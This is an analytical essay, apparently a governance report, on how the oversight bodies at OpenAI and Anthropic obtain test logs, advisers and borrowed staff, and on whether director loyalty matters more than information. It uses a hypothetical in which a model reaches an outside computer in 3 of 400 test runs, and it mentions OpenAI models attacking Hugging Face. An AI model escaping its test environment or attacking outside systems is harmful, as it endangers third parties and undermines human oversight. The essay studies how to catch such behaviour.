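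The trustees may well need lawyers one day, because according to the same account, Anthropic and large enough groups of its long-term stockholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. Two of the account's three authors were partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that advised Anthropic on designing the Trust. The firm is also listed as Anthropic's counsel on the cover of the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026. In a dispute with the company, the trustees would have to find another firm. Anthropic may have agreed to pay for one, but Bilanz reported four days before the filing that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed.

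### Who advises the OpenAI Foundation

The SSC has no rights under Rule 10A-3 either, because it is a committee of a nonprofit and OpenAI's PBC has not yet listed its shares. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list them in 2027 or sooner, but a listing would give those rights to the PBC's audit committee. Members of that committee must sit on the PBC's board, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the State agreements, bars the SSC's chair from that board.

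The Foundation's board can authorise the SSC to hire advisers, and set aside money for them, without a statute. The Foundation can afford it, as its stake in the PBC was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. The board may already have given the SSC this authority. The SSC's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

In the memorandum, California negotiated a right for its attorney general to hire experts to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control of the PBC. The Foundation must repay the reasonable costs. No clause specifically gives the SSC a right to its own outside experts.

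Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of the operating company, OpenAI OpCo, signed the memorandum for the nonprofit. In October 2025 the nonprofit still controlled the whole group, so one legal department could serve all of it. But the memorandum also gave the nonprofit rights against the PBC, including the SSC's effective approval right over safety decisions. If the nonprofit and the PBC ever disagree about those rights, the nonprofit will need its own lawyer.

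OpenAI's board had outside lawyers in 2025. When Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets that February, Andrew Nussbaum of the New York firm Wachtell Lipton replied publicly as the board's counsel. The firm also defended OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Musk's lawsuit. Sharing a firm makes sense while the board and management want the same result, and the directors may have chosen the firm themselves. But sharing one would be a poor arrangement for an inquiry into what Altman's managers had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

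It is unclear whether the Foundation's board has separate counsel today. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer this question in its first annual report on its mission. The memorandum does require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside counsel.

The Foundation could settle the matter with a short resolution that lets the SSC choose any firm that does no work for the PBC, names the SSC as the client, and guarantees a yearly budget that the SSC could exceed if it gave reasons. But most of the directors who would vote on it also sit on the PBC's board.

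### Hiring someone before there is a suspicion

The most serious objection to relying on outsiders is that someone has to call them. In the invented case, no director heard about the 3 runs, so the board would not have known to call even the best law firm. WorldCom also counts against this approach. Cooper and her team, who were permanent employees, went looking for problems and found the fraud that Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had missed. The SEC later considered putting internal auditors under the audit committee's supervision, but most commenters opposed the idea and the SEC left it out of Rule 10A-3.

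Supporters can reply that the law never relied on directors' suspicions alone, since it also requires a route for complaints. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates a similar route for AI safety. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, such reports should also reach the SSC's chair, who is entitled to any safety information that goes to the PBC's board. But an employee has to recognise the danger and trust the channel, and a quarterly report may come too late to affect a release two weeks away.

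Outside lawyers and experts can work on a regular schedule. Financial auditors check a company's accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects fraud. The SSC could likewise hire a laboratory to examine every major model before release.

How much this would catch depends on what the laboratory does. Suppose a risk assessment covers 60 tests, and the laboratory picks six at random and runs each 100 times. It has a 10% chance of picking the test in which the model got out. If the model really does get out in 3 of every 400 runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in 100 runs is

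1 − (397/400)^100 ≈ 53%.

The laboratory would therefore find the problem only about 5% of the time. It would be far more likely to find it by reading the company's logs of all 60 tests, which already record the 3 runs, provided the company hands over the complete logs.

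## The case for a contractual right to the company's own people and data

A hired laboratory, a law firm or a permanent office can only work with the logs it receives. Anthropic chose to address this problem by signing a support agreement with its trustees, and OpenAI by promising one to California's attorney general in 2025. Neither arrangement creates a separate staff, so the overseers borrow people from the company, which already employs those who know its models best.

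### Why borrowing makes sense

Suppose the directors want to know why a model reached an outside computer in 3 of 400 test runs. Someone has to rerun the same version of the model in the same test environment with the same tools. Before release, only the company has that model. It also has the computing power, the records of earlier runs and the engineer who built the environment, who may remember that a network setting was wrong that week. An outside laboratory could spend days working out what this engineer could explain in a short conversation.

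In addition, some employees can already see a model's training data, its internal activity and recent warnings from the company's monitors. An outsider who can only send prompts to the finished model has no direct view of any of this.

Relying on the company's own employees also helps protect its secrets. Thieves and competitors would pay a great deal for a leading model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and each additional person or building with access adds some risk. If an employee investigates from their usual desk, nothing leaves the company, and management loses its most legitimate reason for keeping the overseers out.

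A committee that borrows the company's staff also avoids paying twice for scarce skills. An office with three investigators could not cover biology, computer security and model training equally well. Under a support agreement, the committee could borrow a virologist one week and a network engineer the next.

But people who work closely with the systems may still not understand them. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

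### What Anthropic's trustees may ask for

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman helped Anthropic design the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they described an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". That purpose is broad, because the trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with the responsible development of AI and with the interests of the people it affects.

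Trustees who wanted the log of a safety test could quote two of Anthropic's own statements if the company objected that a single test is an everyday matter. Anthropic did write in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, but one of its examples of proper business for the Trust was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. In July 2026 it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

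Morley and colleagues gave two examples of grounds on which Anthropic may refuse a request: protecting customers' confidential information, and avoiding "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. The second ground looks hard to use because, on a natural reading, Anthropic would still have to meet a request that was merely expensive or probably not worth the trouble. Customer confidentiality is likely to come up more often, because Anthropic's models work inside other companies' systems, and the record of an incident at a bank may be full of the bank's data. Anthropic could remove the sensitive parts, but it would then be deciding what the trustees see when they examine it.

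Some information reaches the trustees without a request. Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the company to share its report on a new model's dangerous capabilities with the trustees before going ahead. Management writes such reports, so the power to request information matters most for checking the information behind them. The trustees could make one standing request, such as for a monthly list of every unexplained test result, so that they would not need to know about a problem before asking.

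Morley and colleagues did not explain whether "resources" includes money for the trustees' own lawyers or experts, which matters because the Trust's stock pays no income. They also did not explain who settles the matter if the company refuses a request.

The trust agreement is now public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo lists an agreement with the founders, two office leases and a chip lease among the exhibits, but no separate agreement on the trustees' access to information and resources. Anthropic may have moved those terms into the trust agreement. If it has not, the contract that determines what the trustees can see is probably still unpublished, and outsiders have only the 2023 description.

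### Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI's version of this right is in paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which sets out what a "Support and Services Agreement" between the public benefit corporation (PBC) and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would contain. The PBC must supply, without charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. The open-ended list includes advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, software tools, operational help and the PBC's employees. Both sides must act reasonably and with the aim of advancing the Foundation's mission.

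If the Foundation and the PBC cannot agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The contract cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. These terms are unusually favorable to the Foundation, which depends on the PBC's help, but most of the directors who would decide a dispute also sit on the PBC's board.

The memorandum gives the PBC few grounds for refusing the Foundation access, though the PBC can argue that a request is unreasonable. For research and intellectual property, the two sides must also design the access to preserve the property's value. That condition affects how the Foundation gets access, for example in a secure room, but gives the PBC no general right to refuse.

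The drafters seem to have had the Foundation's grants in mind at least as much as its oversight. Paragraph 13 refers to "programmatic support", but it does not mention test logs, incident records or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC could argue that overseeing safety is part of the mission and that a log is a resource. It would probably win, because the paragraph's list is only a set of examples, but the dispute could take up a week of the time before a release. The full contract may well be more specific than the paragraph that describes it.

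The memorandum also provides for a second contract, which gives the SSC an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general this contract and any important amendments. The memorandum does not require this for the Support and Services Agreement, so the attorney general might not learn of a change that slowed or narrowed the SSC's access.

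### The SSC chair at the PBC's meetings

Paragraph 10 gives the SSC's chair "full observation rights" at meetings of the PBC's board and all its committees, in addition to the information that goes to the PBC's directors. An observer can notice what the meeting papers leave out, such as which question an executive struggled to answer or how quickly the directors moved on.

Companies often reserve the right to exclude observers while directors discuss legal advice, because an outsider's presence can cause the company to lose its legal privilege. The memorandum contains no such exception. This could matter after a serious incident, when lawyers are likely to be present for much of the discussion.

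But the memorandum gives this right only to the chair, not to the other four members of the SSC, and it does not specify whether the chair may pass on what he hears. Attending meetings is also a lot of work for one part-time volunteer. The PBC promised to have at least three board committees, so if the board and each committee met quarterly, the chair would have at least 16 meetings a year.

The two paragraphs work best together. If the chair hears an executive mention a "rare" anomaly at a meeting, the Foundation can use paragraph 13 to ask for the logs and for the engineer who found it.

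### The contracts side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The trustees | The Foundation (paragraph 13 does not mention the SSC) |
| For what | Information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose | People and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission |
| Grounds for refusal | Customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense or effort, among others | An unreasonable request; access to research must also preserve its value |
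| Who decides a dispute | Not stated in the 2023 account | The Foundation's board |
| Who employs the helpers | Anthropic | The PBC |
| Who pays | Not stated in the 2023 account | The PBC, for its own people and resources |
| Ending or changing the contract | In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently change it without the trustees | The PBC cannot end it without the Foundation's written consent |

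The biggest difference is over who decides a dispute, and the experience of US inspectors general shows how much that can matter. A 1978 law gave them access to all the records of the agencies they investigate. The Justice Department's inspector general had this right on paper from 1988, when Congress created his office. But from 2010, FBI lawyers argued that other laws, such as those on wiretaps and grand juries, let the bureau withhold some records from him. The department he was investigating was able to interpret his right, and its own lawyers concluded in 2015 that he was not entitled to everything. Congress had to pass another law in December 2016 to restore his access.

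Anthropic's contract also looks easier to change. Morley and colleagues described a single set of rules for amending the trust agreement and the other key agreements between the Trust and the company. Under these rules, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the agreements without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since reorganised its stock, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Trustees would have to consider this before pressing an unwelcome request.

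### One request under each contract

Suppose the overseers learn of the 3 test runs nine days before the release. They ask for the complete logs of all 400 runs, enough computing power to repeat the test, and 120 hours of engineers' time, which is a week each from three engineers, including the one who found the problem. If the model really gets out in 3 of every 400 runs, 400 new runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

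At Anthropic, the trustees send this request to the company. The test was internal, so customer confidentiality is unlikely to be a problem, and 120 hours of work is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Management has a better argument if it needs the same three engineers to finish the release, because losing them for a week might cause a delay that could cost far more than their wages. Morley and colleagues did not address whether lost sales count as an "expense". If they do, the company's grounds for refusal are strongest just before a release, when the trustees most need an answer.

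If Anthropic refuses, the trustees can turn to the directors they elected. Delaware law gives every director a broad right to inspect the company's records, so a willing director could demand the logs the same day. As a stockholder, the Trust can also inspect records, but in 2025 Delaware largely limited that right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A lawsuit for the test logs would be difficult and almost certainly take longer than the nine days.

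The trustees would also need to agree among themselves. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of their five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. With four trustees, a vote on whether to press the matter could end two to two. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. The trustees could use that space to disclose how many requests they had made and how many the company had turned down, which might discourage the next refusal even if the disclosure came late.

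At OpenAI, the SSC's chair would make the request for the Foundation. The PBC's directors have probably not received the logs, so he has to rely on paragraph 13. The PBC might object that the logs reveal valuable methods and that it cannot spare the engineers. A secure reading room would address the first objection. The Foundation's board could overrule the second, but its 11 busy directors would have to meet first.

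The SSC can get the logs and engineers faster by halting the release until they arrive, which gives management a strong reason to provide them within hours. A right to information is therefore much more useful to a committee that can make the company wait. Anthropic's trustees have comparable leverage only when the company needs their approval for its Risk Report.

If the PBC still refused, the Foundation could sue it under the contract or replace its directors. California's attorney general could also step in, because disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a case would probably begin with the nonprofit's failure to keep its promises.

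### Going back to the same manager

Both contracts would put the engineer in an awkward position. Suppose she spends a week helping the overseers and concludes that her team leader's phrase "rare, under investigation" hid a serious fault. The following Monday she reports to him again, and he writes her performance review and has a say in her bonus. He might never punish her, but she can't be sure of that while she is writing, so it is safer for her to say the phrase "could have been clearer" than to call it "misleading".

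Management may also influence the work before it starts by choosing which employees to lend. It will tend to offer people their teams can spare, or people it trusts to present the team's work sympathetically. The overseers would then find it hard to tell whether a report was mild because the problem was minor or because the author was cautious.

The California Attorney General's memorandum contains no protection for employees whom the PBC lends to the Foundation, and Morley and colleagues mentioned none at Anthropic. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing safety staff for reporting certain dangers, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking that law or that its conduct poses a specific and substantial danger. A blunt opinion about a colleague's wording might not be protected.

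Research on internal auditors suggests that the worry is realistic. Some companies staff their internal audit departments with people who expect to move into management after a few years. William Messier and colleagues found in 2011 that outside auditors charged these companies higher fees. In an experiment, outside auditors also considered such internal auditors less objective, though no less competent. Margaret Christ and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies that rotated staff this way had lower-quality financial reporting, but that other controls, such as an effective audit committee, could offset the problem. An engineer on loan for a week fears for her present job rather than hoping for a new one, but her career also depends on the people she examines.

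Better loan terms would help. The overseers could name the people they want, and management could object only in writing and with reasons. The overseers would direct the employee's work during the loan and write the review of it. Afterwards the employee could move to another team at the same pay, and the company would need the overseers' consent to dismiss or demote the employee within two years. Still, no contract can prevent a resentful manager from handing out dull assignments. The right to move may also be of little use to a specialist in how AI agents escape from test environments, since only one team at the company may do such work.

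Dividing the work differently would also help. The engineer could retrieve the logs, explain the test environment and repeat the runs, while someone with no job at the company to return to drew the conclusions. Her team leader would still know that she had helped, but she could more easily defend answering factual questions than criticizing him in writing. The overseers would then need at least one person of their own who could understand the logs, and would take on some of the cost and security risk that borrowing staff was meant to avoid.

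## The case that loyalty and power matter more than resources

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) hires someone of its own who can read the logs. Nine days before a release, she tells its members that the model does reach outside computers in about 3 of every 400 runs. They must decide whether to delay a product that the company, its investors and most of their fellow directors want to sell. Sceptics of standing staff, outside advisers and support agreements think oversight usually fails at this point, because better information makes little difference if directors don't want to act on it.

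Staff also serve whoever directs them. The committee appoints the head of the office, sets the budget and decides which questions to pursue. Directors who want to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive can choose a head who feels the same way, or respond to a troubling report by asking for more study. An office like that might even do harm, because outsiders would assume somebody independent had checked.

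Research on ordinary companies gives the sceptics some support. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen counted the directors who had joined each board after its chief executive took office. Where these directors made up a larger share of the board, the chief executive earned more and was less likely to lose the job after poor results. Even directors who met the usual tests of independence were weak monitors if they had joined after the chief executive.

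Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Of the other ten directors of the OpenAI Foundation, only Adam D'Angelo was on the board before then. But when a director joined is a crude guide to who would stand up to Altman, because the nine who joined later include Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors with the fewest ties to the business.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The Foundation could have reduced the overlap in July 2026, when it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its board. Both also joined the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the OpenAI Foundation and the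 company as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

Under the State agreements, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so a director on both boards has the same legal duty on each for these decisions, where a conflict would matter most. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep switching between this duty and their duty to investors on everything else. If the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the coalition argues, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's board means almost nothing.

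Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees the close tie as an advantage because the Foundation's stake pays for its charitable work and grows with the company. Shared directors also get information at PBC meetings that a separate board would have to ask for. But the stake gives the Foundation its own reason to hurry, which would remain even if the nine shared directors were replaced. The Foundation will receive extra PBC stock if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases.

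Some directors have personal business interests as well. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on evidence from *Musk v. Altman* to list several:

- Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo own stock in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the State agreements.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. Across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, his stakes exceed $2 billion.
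- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

D'Angelo's interest matters most here because he is one of the SSC's five members, and a long halt to releases could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. The campaign offers no evidence that any of these interests changed a decision about safety. Still, an investigator on the SSC's staff could only record them.

Investors have less power over OpenAI's directors than the sceptics' argument needs. Their two-thirds vote can remove no more than a third of the PBC's board in any 12 months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. The Foundation also held 26% of the stock at the restructuring. If it voted that stake against a removal, the share of the remaining stock that investors would need is

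(2/3) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 90%.

Microsoft held about 27%, so it could have blocked a removal by siding with the Foundation. Investors have no vote on who belongs to the Foundation's board or the SSC, so a director on both boards who angered them could lose the PBC seat but keep the seat that carries the power to halt a release. The Foundation's board is a greater danger to an outspoken SSC member, because a majority of its directors could presumably replace that member.

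Critics in *Chronicle of Philanthropy* contrasted OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and, they noted, has a fully independent board. A dispute in late 2025 complicates that comparison. The foundation wanted faster changes to the company's board, and seven independent directors left after the disagreement. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became the company's chair too. The foundation won within weeks because it held about 77% of the votes and knew what it wanted. The dispute shows how quickly an owner with enough votes can get its way, but it was about running a drug business, so it doesn't show that a foundation would act as firmly to protect the public.

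### Paul Christiano and the case for expert directors

A company could appoint directors who already understand the subject instead of giving lay directors a staff. OpenAI tried this in September 2026 by appointing Christiano. The State agreements gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board, and his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looks like a public relations move after the attack on Hugging Face.

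If so, OpenAI chose someone poorly suited to it. In his statement on joining, Christiano gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. A member with these views is unlikely to accept the phrase "rare, under investigation" without asking what happened.

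He can also attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. But he can't read 500 incident reports in his spare time, and an expert who never hears about the three test runs can't judge them any better than a layman could. The SSC's other three members could also outvote him and Kolter.

Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu reported in 2005 that share prices tended to rise when companies put accounting experts on their audit committees, but only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong. Share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than the experts' later work, but the result still suggests that an expert is worth more among colleagues who are willing to listen.

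### Who could overrule Anthropic's trustees

In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless against the company's stockholders. Anthropic had not published how large a majority the stockholders needed to amend the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to reach it by themselves. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything to provoke one.

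Trustees also serve one-year terms, which makes them dependent mainly on the other trustees, who decide on renewals by majority vote with no limit on the number of terms. According to Zinner, the trustees must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before making appointments, so management can lobby but cannot dismiss anyone.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first ones. Of those five, only Neil Shah, the current chair, remains. (Christiano was another, and left in 2024.)

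Anthropic's 2026 listing changed who could threaten the trustees. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, now hold a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one. The founders gained one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. They had never held extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported the plan in August.

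Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. This matters more than the old worry about Amazon and Google, because the listing protected the trustees from outside investors but not from the people they oversee. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock weakens one motive for overruling the Trust, but they may still want to get their way on how to run their own company.

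### What the founders' 50.1% decides

| Decision | The Trust | The founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | Elects and removes them, with a check on one seat | No vote |
| The other three directors | No vote | Decides the election |
| Stockholder proposals | No vote | Normally decides the result |
| A merger or a change to the charter | Acts through its directors, since the board must normally approve first | Normally decides the stockholders' vote |
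| Releasing a model | Acts through its directors | No vote |

So the founders cannot use this share to dismiss the directors the Trust has chosen or to order a release. They don't need it to order a release, because two of them already run the company as chief executive and president.

The share belongs to a company owned by all seven founders, and no single founder controls it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary stockholders. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

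The Trust fully controls only three of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the nominating committee on which Daniela Amodei sits can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for the fourth seat, or its removal of that director without cause. Anthropic's employees then vote on the matter. The founders also control three seats, so the fourth director could decide a divided vote.

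One of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and by late October the Trust had still not used its power to fill the seat. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders, and loops found that under the charter in force in early October the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trustees may have been searching carefully for the right person, but they did not need test logs or lawyers to know that the seat was empty. The vacancy is therefore some of the better evidence that a lack of information is not the only problem.

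### Public investigators and compulsory audits

Some sceptics conclude that public authorities or auditors required by law should investigate instead of directors. Unlike a board committee, authorities can compel answers from an engineer who has left the company, and neither the chief executive nor the investors can remove them from office.

OpenAI already answers to several government authorities. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also act against the Foundation's directors if the SSC lets a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. Under the State agreements, senior PBC executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board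 committee must be available twice a year.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by its governor in July 2026, that requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California's governor to make independent audits compulsory.

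The main difficulty is that investigations and audits come late. California's investigation became public in September, about two months after the attack, and the federal demands came a month later. If releases are spread evenly over the year and the auditor arrives at the end, the average model will already have been in use for six months. An auditor could still discover that the monitors had not been running on some tests, which would help with the next model. But if a company is deciding whether to release a model in nine days, somebody with the power to stop the release has to be paying attention that week.

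Public authorities enforce the law, which may permit a release that the mission forbids. The attorneys general in California and Delaware are elected, so their interest in AI may fade with the next campaign. Audits could take over much of the routine checking a standing office would do, but the directors would still make the decision.

### How a written finding can change a vote

The best reply to the sceptics is that directors' resolve depends partly on the evidence they receive. A hesitant member of the SSC would find it harder to ignore a signed report with the log attached than a vague worry, particularly if the minutes show that the report arrived nine days before the release. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors who knowingly disregard their duty to oversee a company breach their duty of loyalty. Courts apply this mostly to ignored signs of illegal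 conduct and rarely find directors liable, but few directors would want to take the risk.

A finding also helps directors defend a decision to act. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it had a 52-page memo from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and fellow director. Sutskever later testified that he had relied heavily on material from one colleague, Mira Murati. The board published none of the memo, so employees had only the phrase about candour to judge by. An independent investigator could have checked the memo with other people and prepared a version for the directors to show staff and investors. That would have improved the directors' chances, though it might not have saved them, since employees also had valuable stock to think about.

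The two views lead to different predictions about what would happen if the Foundation gave the SSC an office and left its five members in place. If a lack of resources was the problem, the committee should begin to impose conditions that management opposes. If loyalty was the problem, the committee will receive more reports, but little will change until its members are replaced. The most revealing cases would be those in which a clear written warning arrived in time and acting on it would have cost OpenAI money.

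Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison. They know that the SSC has asked for delays, but not what its members had read or whether management objected. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to document its important safety decisions as it makes them. If those records also showed when each warning arrived, the attorneys general could see how often the committee knew of a serious danger and let the release go ahead.

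## Whether lack of information is what holds boards back

No experiment has compared boards given their own investigators with boards denied them. The closest substitute is *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), a study of American companies that had to appoint more outside directors. It examines whether these directors do more good at companies that outsiders can easily learn about.

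### Companies that had to add outside directors

The effect of outside directors is hard to measure because a company in trouble may appoint more of them, which can make them seem to have caused the trouble. Duchin and colleagues avoided this problem by using rules adopted between 1999 and 2003. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the stock exchanges required audit committees made up only of independent directors, and the exchanges later required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board. Companies whose audit committees already qualified in 2000 could leave them unchanged, but the others had to find new directors regardless of performance. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed between 2000 and 2005.

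The main comparisons in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, an early draft from 2007, covered about 1,000 companies. About 36% of companies did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. Over the next five years, these companies increased the outside directors' share of their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the other companies did.

To estimate how hard each company was to understand, the economists looked at the stock analysts who forecast its profits. They assumed that outsiders could learn about a company more cheaply if many analysts followed it, if the analysts roughly agreed, and if their forecasts proved accurate. They combined these three measures into an index, C, and modelled the effect of adding outside directors as

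effect on performance = β + γC.

Here β is the effect at the companies that are easiest to learn about, and γ is the change in that effect as information becomes more costly. The estimate of β was positive and that of γ negative, so extra outside directors helped at transparent companies and did harm at opaque ones. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports the size of the effect for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

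| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value compared with the cost of replacing the company's assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Across all companies the effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers had found so little. The directors' own expertise made no significant difference.

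Supporters of board staff can argue that an office of analysts would lower C for the directors, even if the company stayed just as complicated. An AI company probably belongs near the high end of the index. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry" in testimony for *Musk v. Altman*. But if the engineers don't fully understand a model, staff can at best bring directors up to the engineers' level of understanding.

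None of the companies in the study gave its directors a staff, so the argument is an extrapolation. Tung also points out that directors can see far more than stock analysts can. A company that baffles analysts may be clear to its board, and management can make analysts' forecasts more accurate by giving them better guidance. The study measured profits and share prices, which are weak evidence of whether directors would catch a dangerous product.

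The most damaging criticism is that the two groups of companies were already on different paths before the rules changed, as Atanasov and Black (2021) found when they re-examined the data in *The Trouble with Instruments*. Once they compared only similar companies, failure to meet the audit committee rule in 2000 no longer reliably predicted which companies would add outside directors, so the method failed at its first step. In the 2007 draft, the companies that had not met the rule were worth $13.4 billion on average and the others $8.4 billion. Duchin and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2015, but their result is still too fragile to justify a budget for board staff, though it remains a plausible explanation of why outside directors so often disappoint.

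Tung also cites a 2009 study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim that supports the sceptics. They looked at the boards of the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005 and counted each independent director's social ties to the chief executive, such as military service, a shared home region or attending the same university at about the same time. They classed directors with two or more such ties as socially dependent. Chief executives earned an average of $12.8 million a year, but about $3.3 million less where most directors had no business ties and were not socially dependent. Boards that were independent only in the usual sense made no significant difference to pay. Directors set the chief executive's pay themselves and know exactly what it is, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the gap.

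### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members when it dismissed Sam Altman, including Altman himself and Greg Brockman. The other four voted for the dismissal: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Their testimony describes in unusual detail a board that felt uninformed.

Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that this did not surprise Toner, who was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help it oversee the company. In a 2024 podcast, Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified that the directors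 had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

In the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey described the two incidents that come closest to the problem board staff are meant to solve. Both involved the deployment safety board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review new models. Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

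One staff member with access to the panel's records could have found both problems, probably within days. The directors learned of one because Toner asked for a document, and of the other by luck.

By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's directors had plenty of allegations but hardly any independent checks on them. Sutskever's 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he had checked little of it. The independent directors had asked him for screenshots, and most or all of those he supplied came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

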